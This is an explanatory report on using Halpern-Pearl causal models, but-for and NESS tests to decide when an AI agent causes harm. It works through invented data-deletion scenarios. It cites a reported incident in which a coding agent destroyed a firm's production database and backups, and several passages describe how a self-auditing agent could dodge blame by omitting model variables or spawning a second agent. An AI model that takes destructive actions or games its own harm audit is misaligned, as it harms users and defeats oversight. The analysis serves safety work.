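# Computing causal responsibility to decide when an AI agent counts as doing harm

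## What has to be decided and the tools for deciding it

Causal responsibility is the part an agent's conduct played in bringing about an outcome. Courts need a test for it because a judge must decide whether the defendant caused a loss before awarding damages, and philosophers have long argued over what the test should be. Computer scientists have had a mathematical version since 2001, when Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defined causation within a formal model of a situation. Researchers now use later versions of that definition to work out when an AI agent, such as a language model with access to a company's computers, counts as having done harm.

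People rely on an informal sense of harm to follow the rule "do no harm". In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue that autonomous systems lack this sense and therefore need a formal definition. Language models can now talk about harm fluently, which weakens the argument somewhat, but checking an agent's choices still requires a test whose steps can be written down and repeated.

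On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software firm that serves car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a single call to the firm's cloud provider that deleted the data in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, though PC Gamer reported that the incident ended well thanks to the cloud provider. We can see what the agent caused here without a theory, but we need one when something else would have destroyed the data anyway, or when the agent merely let it happen.

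### Why outcomes are not enough

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two hypothetical treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are the same, but half of the patients Treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without it, whereas Treatment 1 kills no one. Richens, Beard and Thompson observe that doctors favour Treatment 1.

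An agent that scores its choices by survival rates the treatments equally. A designer could fix this for this disease by marking deaths under Treatment 2 as worse, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such patch is safe in general. For any score that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make a needlessly harmful action score best, even if the agent retrains after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if another action serves the person at least as well on average and causes less harm.

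The theorem assumes that the person's welfare depends on the outcome, not only on which action the agent picks. It also relies on the paper's own definition of harm, and it shows that a damaging change exists, not that one is likely. The underlying reason for the result is that a record of outcomes contains only what happened, so it doesn't show whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it.

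A rule against doing harm also differs from the goal of reducing harm. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, described as "restrictions on the actions Claude itself actively performs". For example, Claude must never assist an attack with biological weapons, but the prohibition does not require it to prevent such attacks. Anthropic accepts the awkward consequence that Claude should not undermine human oversight even where doing so would stop someone else's attack. But the prohibitions can never conflict, because Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing to act. Philosophers call a rule of this form an agent-centred restriction. The philosopher Douglas Portmore defines such a restriction as one that forbids an act even when performing it would stop two or more other people from each doing something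 morally comparable.

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots were under a wider rule, which also barred them from letting humanity come to harm through inaction. A robot under that rule has little need to distinguish the harms it causes from the harms it fails to prevent, since the rule covers both. An agent under a restriction against causing harm always has to distinguish them. If it counts too few harms as caused by its actions, it may destroy things that something else was about to destroy. If it counts too many, every misfortune it could have averted becomes a breach, and the restriction becomes a duty to prevent all harm.

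A rule that binds only what the agent does presupposes a line between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who pushes a swimmer's head under water does harm, while someone who stands on the bank and does not throw the life preserver allows it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out, the agent could have prevented the death in both cases, so the power to prevent it cannot distinguish them. Intention does not distinguish them either. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed unintentionally, while a man who lets a child drown in order to inherit a fortune has intentionally allowed a death. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that doing harm is in itself worse than allowing it, and nearly all their opponents hold that it is. Philosophers also disagree about where the line runs.

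### Causal models, interventions and the but-for test

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general causal law, while "David's thirty years of smoking gave him cancer last year" is a claim about an actual cause, a particular event that brought about a particular outcome. Responsibility depends on actual causes, and the tool for finding them is a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine each variable's value from the others.

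Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces the method with a forest fire. Three variables describe it, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: *Lightning*, *Match* (an arsonist drops a lit match) and *Fire*. If the wood is so wet that only both together will set it alight, the equation is

*Fire* = min(*Lightning*, *Match*)

where min picks the smaller of the two values. Whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist drops the match depend on factors outside the model, such as the weather and the arsonist's state of mind. The values of these background factors make up the context, which fixes what actually happens. Suppose that the context makes both *Lightning* and *Match* equal to 1. Then *Fire* = min(1, 1) = 1, and the forest burns.

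To work out what would have happened if the arsonist had kept the match in the box, we replace the equation for *Match* with *Match* = 0, leave the context and all other equations alone, and recompute: *Fire* = min(1, 0) = 0. This replacement is called an intervention. It works because the equals sign behaves as it does in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. If a volcano sets the forest alight, *Fire* becomes 1 while *Lightning* and *Match* keep their values. The models here also contain no loops, so each context has exactly one solution, which we can find by computing the variables in order.

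Lightning does not always start a fire. Halpern could have put probabilities into the equations, but he prefers to keep them deterministic and to include in the context everything else that affects the outcome, such as the dryness of the wood. Any uncertainty is then about which context is the actual one.

The but-for test, which lawyers use, now takes one line. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the formal version. The event *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of an outcome φ, in a model *M* with context *u*, if both actually happen and some other value *x′* satisfies

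(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*] ¬φ

In words, the outcome does not occur after an intervention that sets *X* to *x′*. In the wet forest, the match and the lightning both pass this test, so one fire can have two but-for causes. If the wood is dry instead, either source is enough, and the equation becomes *Fire* = max(*Lightning*, *Match*), the larger of the two values. Without the match, *Fire* = max(1, 0) = 1, and without the lightning, *Fire* is again 1, so neither is a but-for cause of the fire.

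The method looks for causes using a model that already contains causal information. Halpern argues that this is not circular, because the equations express only the effects of interventions, on which people mostly agree, and do not settle which event caused the outcome on a given occasion. The verdict still depends on the model. If a model has no variable for smoking, smoking cannot come out as a cause of anyone's cancer. Halpern counts this dependence as a merit because it moves the argument to which model better represents the world. The merit is less obvious when an agent builds the model of its own conduct, since the agent could avoid being found at fault by leaving out a variable.

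### Four ways to lose the data

This report compares the tests using an invented case with four variants. An AI agent works on a company's servers, and by noon the data are gone (*L* = 1). In each variant, the context sets the agent's choice and the events around it, and the equations determine everything else.

| Variant | Variables that the context sets | Equations | The agent's choice reversed | But-for cause? |
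|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early deletion: the agent deletes the data at 10:00, and a scheduled job would have deleted them at 10:05 | *A* = 1 (agent sends the delete command), *J* = 1 (job is scheduled) | *WA* = *A*; *WJ* = min(*J*, 1 − *WA*); *L* = max(*WA*, *WJ*) | *A* ← 0 gives *WA* = 0, *WJ* = 1, *L* = 1 | No |
| 2. Double deletion: the agent and a second agent send delete commands at the same moment | *A* = 1, *B* = 1 (second agent sends its command) | *L* = max(*A*, *B*) | *A* ← 0 gives *L* = max(0, 1) = 1 | No |
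| 3. Uncancelled job: the agent sees the scheduled job and does not cancel it | *J* = 1, *C* = 0 (agent does not cancel) | *L* = min(*J*, 1 − *C*) | *C* ← 1 gives *L* = min(1, 0) = 0 | Yes |
| 4. Disabled backups: the agent turns off the backups, and a disk then fails | *O* = 1 (agent turns backups off), *F* = 1 (disk fails) | *K* = 1 − *O*; *L* = min(*F*, 1 − *K*) | *O* ← 0 gives *K* = 1, *L* = 0 | Yes |

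In the early deletion, *WA* is 1 if the agent's command wipes the data and *WJ* is 1 if the job does, which is possible only while there are data left to wipe. With the disabled backups, *K* is 1 if a backup copy exists. The two wiping variables don't change the but-for verdict. But without them the early deletion would reduce to *L* = max(*A*, *J*), the same form as the double deletion, and no test on the equations could distinguish an agent that acted first from one that acted at the same time as another. Halpern and Pearl added similar variables to a much-discussed example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's stone arrives first.

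So by the but-for test, the agent is not a cause in the two variants where it sent a delete command, but it is a cause in the two where it did not. Most people would say nearly the opposite about who did the damage.

The early deletion is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can act. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, but intuitively the drone still harmed them. The double deletion is a case of overdetermination, in which each of two causes would have been enough alone. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), a paper on software-controlled machines, gives the standard illustration, in which two arsonists drop matches and either match would have started the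 fire. Neither arsonist is a but-for cause of the fire, but each is an actual cause.

For the uncancelled job, the error is in the opposite direction. The agent contributed to the loss by omission, failing to take an action that was available. *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment* (Henne, Niemi and colleagues, 2019) describes a general tendency to judge actions more causal than inactions. The disabled backups are harder to classify. Turning them off is a safeguard removal, because it disables something that would have prevented the harm. In experiments on cases with this structure, people tend to name the event that produced the damage, here the disk failure, as the cause, but their answers shift with how normal each event seems. Those experiments used other stories, so the contrast with ordinary opinion is an inference for all four variants, and a weaker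 one for the backups.

A mistake about causation would carry over into the moral judgement. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between acting and omitting affects people's moral judgements mainly through their causal judgements. The mistake would also create a problem for a rule like Anthropic's. Refusal satisfies every prohibition only if doing nothing never counts as a breach, but under the but-for test, an agent that does nothing while the scheduled job runs has caused the loss.

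Specifying exactly when the loss happened only partly repairs the but-for test. The data vanished at 10:00 and would have lasted until 10:05 without the agent, so the agent is a but-for cause of their vanishing at 10:00. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett defended his account of doing harm in the same way when Frances Howard-Snyder raised the case of an assassin whose partner will shoot if he hesitates. Howard-Snyder replied that the case can be changed so that the partner's bullet would kill at the same moment. In the double deletion the timing is already the same, so specifying it doesn't help. Exact timing also makes a cause of anything that shifts the deletion by a second, including a slow network.

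The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In the early deletion example, *A* has two values, sending the command and not sending it. If we add a third, in which the agent leaves the data alone and cancels the job, the data would survive, so the deletion becomes a but-for cause. The definition requires only that some alternative would have avoided the outcome, without specifying which alternatives are fair to consider.

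These structures may be common in practice. In *Audita*, a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, Du and Chen (2026) assume that harms in such groups routinely involve overdetermination, preemption or omissions, and that naming a single culprit misrepresents them. They offer this as a reason for building their system, not as a measured frequency, but all three could easily arise in a company that runs many agents alongside old scheduled jobs.

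The first thing to repair is the definition of causation. Halpern's modified definition keeps the but-for test but allows some other variables to be frozen at their actual values, which is why the model includes *WA* and *WJ*. When several causes were each sufficient, a yes-or-no answer is too coarse, and each cause needs a degree of responsibility. The definition of harm must also separate doing from allowing, because one that accepts every but-for cause still holds the agent responsible for the job it didn't cancel. Whether a change the agent caused counts as a harm depends on a comparison with some default, and Beckers and colleagues hold that it makes sense to ask how much harm there was only after establishing that there was some. All these tests apply to a finished event in a known context. An agent that is to forbid itself harm must run them before it acts, when it does not yet know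 whether the disk will fail.

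## Testing whether the action caused the outcome when a backup cause stood ready

Under the but-for test, the agent's early deletion did not cause the loss, because the scheduled job would have wiped the data anyway. But the job wiped nothing, because the data were already gone by 10:05. Halpern's modified definition lets us hold that fact fixed while we remove the agent's command. Without the command, and with the job still wiping nothing, the data survive, so in this sense the loss depended on the command.

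### The three conditions

Halpern defines the event *X* = *x* as an actual cause of the outcome φ, in a model *M* with context *u*, if it meets three conditions. *X* can be one variable or a set of variables.

- AC1: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ φ. The event and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ, for some other value *x′* and some set *W* of other variables, where *w* stands for the values that those variables actually had. The outcome disappears when we change the event and freeze the variables in *W*.
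- AC3: No smaller part of *X* = *x* meets AC1 and AC2. The cause has no superfluous parts.

AC1 alone rules out the scheduled job's wiping of the data as a cause of the loss, because the job did not wipe the data.

If *W* is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under the modified definition. If *W* is not empty, we can choose which variables to freeze, but not the values at which we freeze them. Freezing a variable makes a difference only if it would otherwise have responded to the change in *X*. In the early deletion, for example, freezing the fact that the job was on the schedule would change nothing, since the agent's command has no effect on the schedule. Halpern calls the frozen set, its values and the alternative *x′* together a witness. A witness is useful because it lets other people inspect the exact hypothetical situation on which the verdict rests.

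AC3 excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC3 matters most when no single event passes AC2. In the dry forest, neither the lightning nor the match passes alone, so the cause is the pair, and each event is part of a cause. Overdetermination of this kind needs a finer measure of causation than a yes-or-no answer.

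### Suzy and Billy

The standard example of preemption comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's stone hits first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Nearly everyone says that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, broke the bottle.

The obvious model has three variables, *ST* (Suzy throws), *BT* (Billy throws) and *BS* (the bottle shatters), with the equation

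*BS* = max(*ST*, *BT*)

Without Suzy's throw, *BS* = max(0, 1) = 1, and without Billy's, *BS* = max(1, 0) = 1. We could swap the two names without changing the model, so no definition that uses only this model can single out Suzy. Under the modified definition, the two throws together are the cause and each is part of it. That would be right if both stones had hit the bottle at once, but with only these three variables, the model is the same for that story and Hall's.

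We therefore add *SH* (Suzy's stone hits the bottle) and *BH* (Billy's stone hits the bottle while it is still intact):

*SH* = *ST*
*BH* = min(*BT*, 1 − *SH*)
*BS* = max(*SH*, *BH*)

Both children throw, so *SH* = 1, *BH* = min(1, 0) = 0 and *BS* = 1. To test Suzy's throw, we freeze *BH* at its actual value of 0 and set *ST* to 0. Then *SH* = 0 and *BS* = max(0, 0) = 0. The bottle survives, so AC2 holds and Suzy's throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we set *BT* to 0. Suzy's stone still hits, so *BS* = 1. Freezing other variables at their actual values cannot change this, because *SH* is already 1, so Billy's throw fails AC2. His throw is not part of a larger cause either, because Suzy's throw satisfies AC2 on its own and any set containing both throws therefore fails AC3.

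The witness for Suzy is an odd situation in which Billy throws with perfect aim and misses, though no other stone is in the way. AC2 requires only that the model can represent this situation, not that it is likely. A gust of wind would be enough to make Billy miss.

A sceptic might reply that we have built the answer into the model. The 2005 version of *Causes and Explanations* takes this worry seriously. It considers giving the bottle three values, for intact, shattered as a result of Suzy's stone and shattered as a result of Billy's, and admits that this borders on cheating because the modeller must identify the cause in order to assign the value. It then offers a model whose later variables do not record whose stone it was. They record only whether a stone hits the bottle at each moment and whether the bottle is broken by then:

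*H*₁ = *ST*, *BS*₁ = *H*₁
*H*₂ = min(*BT*, 1 − *BS*₁), *BS*₂ = max(*BS*₁, *H*₂)

The same rule applies at both moments: a stone can hit the bottle only if the bottle is still whole, and a broken bottle stays broken. No stone hit at the second moment, so *H*₂ = 0. If we hold *H*₂ at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle is intact at the end. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle still breaks. The verdict therefore depends on the order of events, which a camera could establish, and not on a label that names the culprit.

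### The early deletion

The first variant of the lost data has the same structure, with a wipe by the agent's command (*WA*) and a wipe by the job (*WJ*) in place of the two hits. Its equations are *WA* = *A*, *WJ* = min(*J*, 1 − *WA*) and *L* = max(*WA*, *WJ*). In the actual case, *A* and *J* are both 1.

| Change | Frozen | *WA* | *WJ* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
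| *A* ← 0 | None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *A* ← 0 | *WJ* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *J* ← 0 | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *J* ← 0 | *WA* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row is the witness, so the agent's command is a cause of the loss. The job is not a cause because it fails the test whichever variables are frozen.

This result does not depend on describing the loss as "the loss at 10:00". Suppose the payroll run fails at noon because the data are gone. It would have failed at the same minute and in the same way if the job had deleted them, but the agent's command is still a cause of the failure, by the same witness. *Causes and Explanations* makes the point with an example in which Joe cannot drink a cocktail from the broken bottle that evening, and concludes that hastening or delaying an outcome cannot be the basic principle of causation.

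Investigators should also test a suspected cause directly against the final outcome instead of linking each event to the one before it. The philosopher David Lewis once proposed that a cause must connect to its effect through a chain of but-for links. In the timed model of the bottle, no such chain connects Suzy's throw to the final breakage. A chain can also exist when the first event did not cause the last. In another of Hall's stories, a doctor treats Billy on Monday, so a second doctor does not treat him on Tuesday, and a double dose would have killed him. Monday's treatment caused the lack of treatment on Tuesday, which caused Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment did not cause him to be alive, since he would have lived without it. An investigator who traces server logs backwards one step at a time could likewise mistake the first event for a cause of the outcome.

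Under the modified definition, the agent is still a cause in the cases of the uncancelled job and the disabled backups, because it is a but-for cause in both. In the double deletion, the agent's command becomes part of a cause.

### Why Halpern froze only actual values

Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions gave the investigator more freedom. The original definition of 2001 has the same AC1 and AC3, but its version of AC2 lets us set the other variables to any values, including ones they never had. That is too permissive by itself. We could imagine that Suzy never threw, observe that the bottle's fate then depends on Billy, and blame him. So the original AC2 has a second half:

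(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W* ← *w*, *Z′* ← *z*] φ

Here *w* can be any values, *Z′* is any selection of the variables outside *W*, and *z* stands for their actual values. If we put the event back but keep the imagined changes, the outcome must occur, even after we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. This condition rules out Billy's throw as a cause, because the bottle does not break when Suzy's throw is removed, his throw is in place and *BH* is back at its actual value of 0.

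In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that this condition gets wrong. Two things could kill a prisoner: B firing a gun that A has loaded for him, or C firing a gun that C loaded himself. In the event, A loads the gun, B holds his fire, and C shoots. Writing *Load* for A's loading and *ShootB* and *ShootC* for the shots, we have

*Death* = max(min(*Load*, *ShootB*), *ShootC*) = max(min(1, 0), 1) = 1

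C's shot is a but-for cause of the death. A loaded a gun that nobody fired, so A should not count as a cause. But the original definition lets us imagine that B shoots and C does not. The prisoner then dies if A loaded the gun and lives otherwise, so A counts as a cause of the death under that definition. An agent would be in A's position if it wrote a deletion script that nobody ran, and a person then deleted the data by hand.

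The updated definition of 2005 closes this gap by requiring the outcome to occur even if we make only some of the imagined changes. Formally, *W* ← *w* in the second half becomes *W′* ← *w*, for every subset *W′* of *W*. If we cancel C's shot but don't imagine B shooting, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so the condition fails and A is no longer a cause. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that the stricter condition stops the imagined changes from concealing another cause of the outcome, which in this case was B's imaginary shot.

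C actually shot, and the modified definition does not let us suppose otherwise, so the prisoner dies whether or not A loads the gun.

Halpern's main reason for the restriction is that people argue about causes by appealing to what actually happened. To show that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, we point out that her stone hit it and his didn't. The restriction also makes the second half of AC2 unnecessary. If we put the event back and hold the other variables at their actual values, we are back in the actual situation, where the outcome occurred. The test is therefore simpler to state and requires less computation.

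The modified definition also removes other strange verdicts. Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher, considered an election in which 17 people vote for the winner, 2 for the runner-up and none for a third candidate. Under the earlier definitions, the two votes for the runner-up are causes of the winner's victory. This is because if eight of the winner's supporters switched to the third candidate, the score would be 9–2–8, and a runner-up supporter could then produce a tie by also switching to the third candidate. The modified definition does not allow the eight imaginary switches, so the runner-up's supporters are not causes.

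*Causes and Explanations* had already considered freezing variables only at their actual values, but rejected the restriction because it misses causes that show up only when we imagine other values. For example, lightning and a dropped match may both strike a dry forest when either alone would have started the fire. Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. He proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones. So if we count parts as causes, the modified definition can rule out causes that the earlier ones accepted, but it can't add new ones.

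Freezing can still give the wrong answer. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we freeze the poison in the cup and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so all three definitions count the antidote as a cause of the survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. By this reasoning, an agent could take credit for averting a danger it had provoked. Halpern concedes that no version of the definition handles the case alone. He excludes the witness, here the situation with poison but no antidote, as too abnormal to count, which requires adding a ranking of situations by how normal they are. He claims that the modified definition is useful, but not that he has proved it is the right one.

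### How the choice of variables can flip a verdict

We can also clear A without changing the definition. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, adds a variable for whether B fires a loaded gun, equal to min(*Load*, *ShootB*). Its actual value is 0. The original definition requires us to restore that value, and once we do, the imagined shot kills nobody and A is cleared. Halpern proves that whenever the updated definition clears a single event that the original one implicates, adding variables to the model can clear it under the original definition too. But the added variables may have no natural meaning.

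If adding a variable to a model can replace changing the definition of causation, a verdict is only as reliable as the choice of variables. Hall's railway switch example shows how much can depend on that choice. A train approaches a junction, and an engineer flips the switch so that the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Halpern compares three models of this case to examine whether flipping the switch caused the arrival.

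| Variables between the flip and the arrival | When the train arrives | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable for the track the train takes | Always | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Two variables: left track blocked, right track blocked | If its track is clear | Cause | Not a cause |
| Two variables: train runs on the left track, train runs on the right track | If it runs on either | Cause | Cause |

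In the model with blocked tracks, the earlier definitions let us imagine an obstacle on the left track, so that the train arrives only because of the flip. The modified definition doesn't allow this, because both tracks were in fact clear. But in the last model, it lets us hold fixed the fact that the train did not run on the left track. If we then leave the switch alone, the train runs on neither track and never arrives, so the flip is a cause.

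Most people would call this verdict absurd, but the same calculation identified the agent as a cause in the early deletion. If we assume the job is scheduled, *WJ* is 1 exactly when *WA* is 0, just as the train runs on the left track exactly when it does not run on the right. The loss and the arrival are each the maximum of two such variables. If deleting the data is a cause and flipping the switch is not, the reason must be what the variables stand for.

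Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, propose that separate variables should represent things that can vary independently, and that the values of a single variable should exclude one another. A train cannot be on both tracks at once, so the track it takes belongs in one variable. The agent's command and the scheduled job need separate variables because they are separate processes. The job could crash even if the agent had left the data alone, and then neither would have wiped anything. Halpern points out that adding a variable to a model commits us to being able to intervene on it.

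This is a good but not conclusive reason for treating the cases differently, because a train can derail at the junction and run on neither track. Halpern and Hitchcock recommend the variables for blocked tracks if the modeller wants to allow for such accidents. The modified definition gives the expected answer with those variables, so the result depends on the modeller choosing to include them.

### Can the modeller get any answer?

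The 2001 version of *Causes and Explanations* acknowledged that much depends on choosing the "right" variables and that it had no general theory for doing so. This invites the objection that anyone who wants a particular verdict can pick the variables that produce it.

Some ways of doing this are illegitimate. Halpern shows that, under the updated definition, we can make Billy's throw a cause again by adding a variable that gives it a second way to affect the bottle. This changes the story, because his throw now has an effect it didn't have before. To rule this out, Halpern requires the larger model to be a conservative extension of the smaller one, which means that every intervention on the old variables must affect those variables just as it did before.

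The model of the early deletion passes this test because each combination of *A* and *J* gives the same *L* whether or not the model includes the two wiping variables. But a model in which the job wipes the data first and the agent's command finds nothing to delete also passes, and it implies that the agent did not cause the outcome. The test therefore can't determine which model is correct, but a server log can, since it records which process wiped the data.

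The requirement also doesn't make verdicts stable. Halpern proves that, under the updated definition, a series of conservative extensions can switch a verdict between yes and no endlessly. The proof relies on setting the new variables to values they didn't actually take, which the modified definition forbids. But verdicts can change under the modified definition too. In the railway switch example, adding the two variables for where the train runs turns a non-cause into a cause, even though every fact about the switch and the arrival stays the same. Halpern recovers a good deal of stability by discounting abnormal situations, but this requires a strong assumption about what is normal.

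Halpern and Hitchcock accept that judgements of actual causation are partly subjective. After a car crash, a traffic engineer may blame the design of the road, a sociologist the pub nearby and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up, and a causal model with suitable variables can support each of them. They argue that a model makes the disagreement explicit. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, and anyone can in principle check them by experiment. The choice of variables is still open to criticism, so a lawyer who blames faulty brakes must defend the model behind that claim, and the opposing lawyer can propose a variable that it omits. If the verdict settles as the two sides add detail, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled, but if it keeps changing, that is a reason to distrust it.

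The reply is convincing for a courtroom, where someone has an interest in finding the missing variable, but an agent that checks its own conduct has no opponent. One remedy is for a company to fix in advance which events its servers log and its causal models include, much as the program's specification determined the variables in an analysis of software errors that Halpern mentions. The agent then couldn't leave out an inconvenient variable, but it also couldn't add one that the company had forgotten.

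Building a model at all may be the larger obstacle. Fatemi and Gowda (2024), in *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, object that Halpern and Pearl's approach assumes we already know how the events in a system depend on one another, and that it often leaves time implicit. They give the example of a simple Atari game, which has nearly 30,000 variables at each time step. They propose learning from data how each event changes the minimum probability of a later one, taken over all the actions that might follow. An event is a cause only if it raises this minimum and meets some other conditions. This avoids writing down equations, but it handles preemption badly. If nobody could have stopped the scheduled job, the loss was already certain before the agent acted, so the agent's command did not raise the minimum probability and would not be a cause. The timed model of the bottle partly answers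 their objection about time. A data loss on a company's servers also involves far fewer relevant events than a video game does, and their order is often recorded.

### Running the test

For a finished event, the test comes down to a short procedure.

1. List the agent's action, the outcome and every process that could have produced the outcome. Give each process a variable for whether it actually did so.
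2. Write the equations, compute all the values in the actual context, and check them against the record. If they disagree, correct the model before going on.
3. Change the agent's action to an available alternative and recompute. If the outcome disappears, the action is a but-for cause.
4. If the outcome remains, find the variables that respond to the action. Freeze them at their actual values, one at a time and then in combination, and recompute each time. If the outcome disappears, the action is a cause. Write down the witness and check that it describes something that could happen.
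5. If no choice of frozen variables works, change other events together with the action. If the outcome then disappears and no smaller group of changes would have been enough, the action is part of a cause.
6. Add any variable that a critic could reasonably ask for, and see whether the verdict holds.

Most of the signs of a bad model come from Halpern and Hitchcock's examples:

- No variable records which process reached the outcome first. The suspects are then interchangeable, as Suzy and Billy were in the model with three variables. In a shooting, the missing variable might be the side on which the bullet entered.
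- One variable covers two events that could both happen or both fail to happen. If a single variable is 1 when Suzy's stone hits and 0 when Billy's does, the bottle breaks in either case, and no choice of frozen variables can make Suzy's throw a cause.
- Two variables are logically connected. If one records whether Martha says hello and another whether she says hello loudly, we cannot set the first to no and the second to yes. "The agent deleted a file" and "the agent deleted every file" have the same defect.
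- A variable has too few values. Soldiers who receive the order to march from both a sergeant and a major obey the major. A model in which each officer either gives that order or stays silent cannot express this, because the two orders never conflict.
- The equations run in a circle. A careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and will start a fire if he goes. With one variable for fire at any time, he camps only if there is no fire and there is a fire only if he camps, so the equations have no solution. Separate variables for May and June remove the problem.
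- The name of a value already contains the verdict, as in "shattered as a result of Suzy's stone". In an agent's log, an entry such as "data lost due to scheduled job" would have the same flaw, and the investigator should replace it with the times at which each process ran and what it found on the disk.

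## Sharing out responsibility when several causes each sufficed

In the double deletion, either agent's command would have wiped the data, just as either the lightning or the match would have burned the dry forest. Freezing a variable solved the early deletion case, but it doesn't help here. The only variable we could freeze is *B*, the second agent's command, and if that command stays in place, the data are lost whatever the first agent does.

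Under Halpern and Pearl's older definitions, we can suppose that the second agent sent nothing. The loss then depends on the first agent's command, so that command is a cause by itself. By the same argument, so is the second agent's command. Under the modified definition, only the pair of commands is a cause, and each command is part of that cause.

Halpern sees merit in both answers. The older answer has support from ordinary usage, since what people call a cause is often part of a cause under the modified definition. But the modified definition distinguishes the dry forest from the wet one, where the lightning and the match are each a full cause.

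### Why parts of causes have to count

Suppose a rule forbids agents to cause data loss but counts only full causes. An agent that wanted the data gone could start a second agent and have it send the same command at the same moment. Neither command would be a full cause, so neither agent would break the rule. The rule must therefore count parts of causes too. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) does this by treating every event in a Halpern–Pearl cause as a cause in its own right.

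The line between parts and full causes also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern shows this by adding variables to the dry forest that record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. The equivalent for the double deletion is:

*OnlyA* = min(*A*, 1 − *B*)
*OnlyB* = min(*B*, 1 − *A*)
*Both* = min(*A*, *B*)
*L* = max(*OnlyA*, *OnlyB*, *Both*)

In the actual case *Both* is 1 and the other two are 0. If we freeze *OnlyB* at 0 and remove the agent's command, *Both* falls to 0 and the data survive. Each agent's command is now a full cause. Halpern defends this result on the grounds that including these variables suggests we care how the outcome came about, and without the agent's command it would have come about differently.

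A lopsided version of the model is more worrying. Halpern also considers a forest model that records only whether the match acted alone. In that model the lightning is a cause of the fire, and the match is not even part of one. An agent could do the same by keeping *OnlyA* and dropping the other two variables:

*L* = max(*B*, *OnlyA*)

If we freeze *OnlyA* at 0 and remove the second agent's command, the data survive, so the second agent's command is a cause by itself. If we remove the first agent's command instead, *L* is still 1. The first agent's command can't be part of a larger cause either, because the second agent's command is already a cause by itself. Every combination of commands gives the same *L* as before, so the new model is a conservative extension of the old one, but the first agent has no responsibility in it.

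Halpern considers the lopsided verdict correct if we care only about the lightning, but an agent that audits itself could exploit it. One safeguard is to require that any model that includes a mechanism for one candidate cause also include the matching mechanism for all the others.

### The NESS test

Lawyers can deal with overdetermination using the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, an event is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to some set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that event.

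In the double deletion, the set containing only the agent's command was enough to lose the data, and the empty set was not, so the command is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second agent's command. The NESS test therefore gives the same result here as Halpern and Pearl's older definitions, and as the modified definition if parts of causes count. We also don't have to imagine that the second agent held back, since the set can omit its command.

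The word "sufficient" causes a problem for the test. In the early deletion, the scheduled job was also enough to guarantee that the data would be gone by noon, so the test seems to make the job a cause. Halpern makes this objection with a variant of one of Wright's examples, in which Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison acts. Wright answers that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoned tea is sufficient for her death even without that condition, because she dies either way.

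*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) uses causal models to repair the test. A set of events is strongly sufficient if it guarantees the outcome in every context, even when we hold any other variables at their actual values. In the early deletion, the job wiped nothing, so *WJ* = 0. If we hold *WJ* at 0 in a context where the agent sends no command, the data survive even though the job is scheduled. The job is therefore not strongly sufficient, and it is not a necessary element of any larger strongly sufficient set, so it is not a cause. The agent's command is strongly sufficient by itself.

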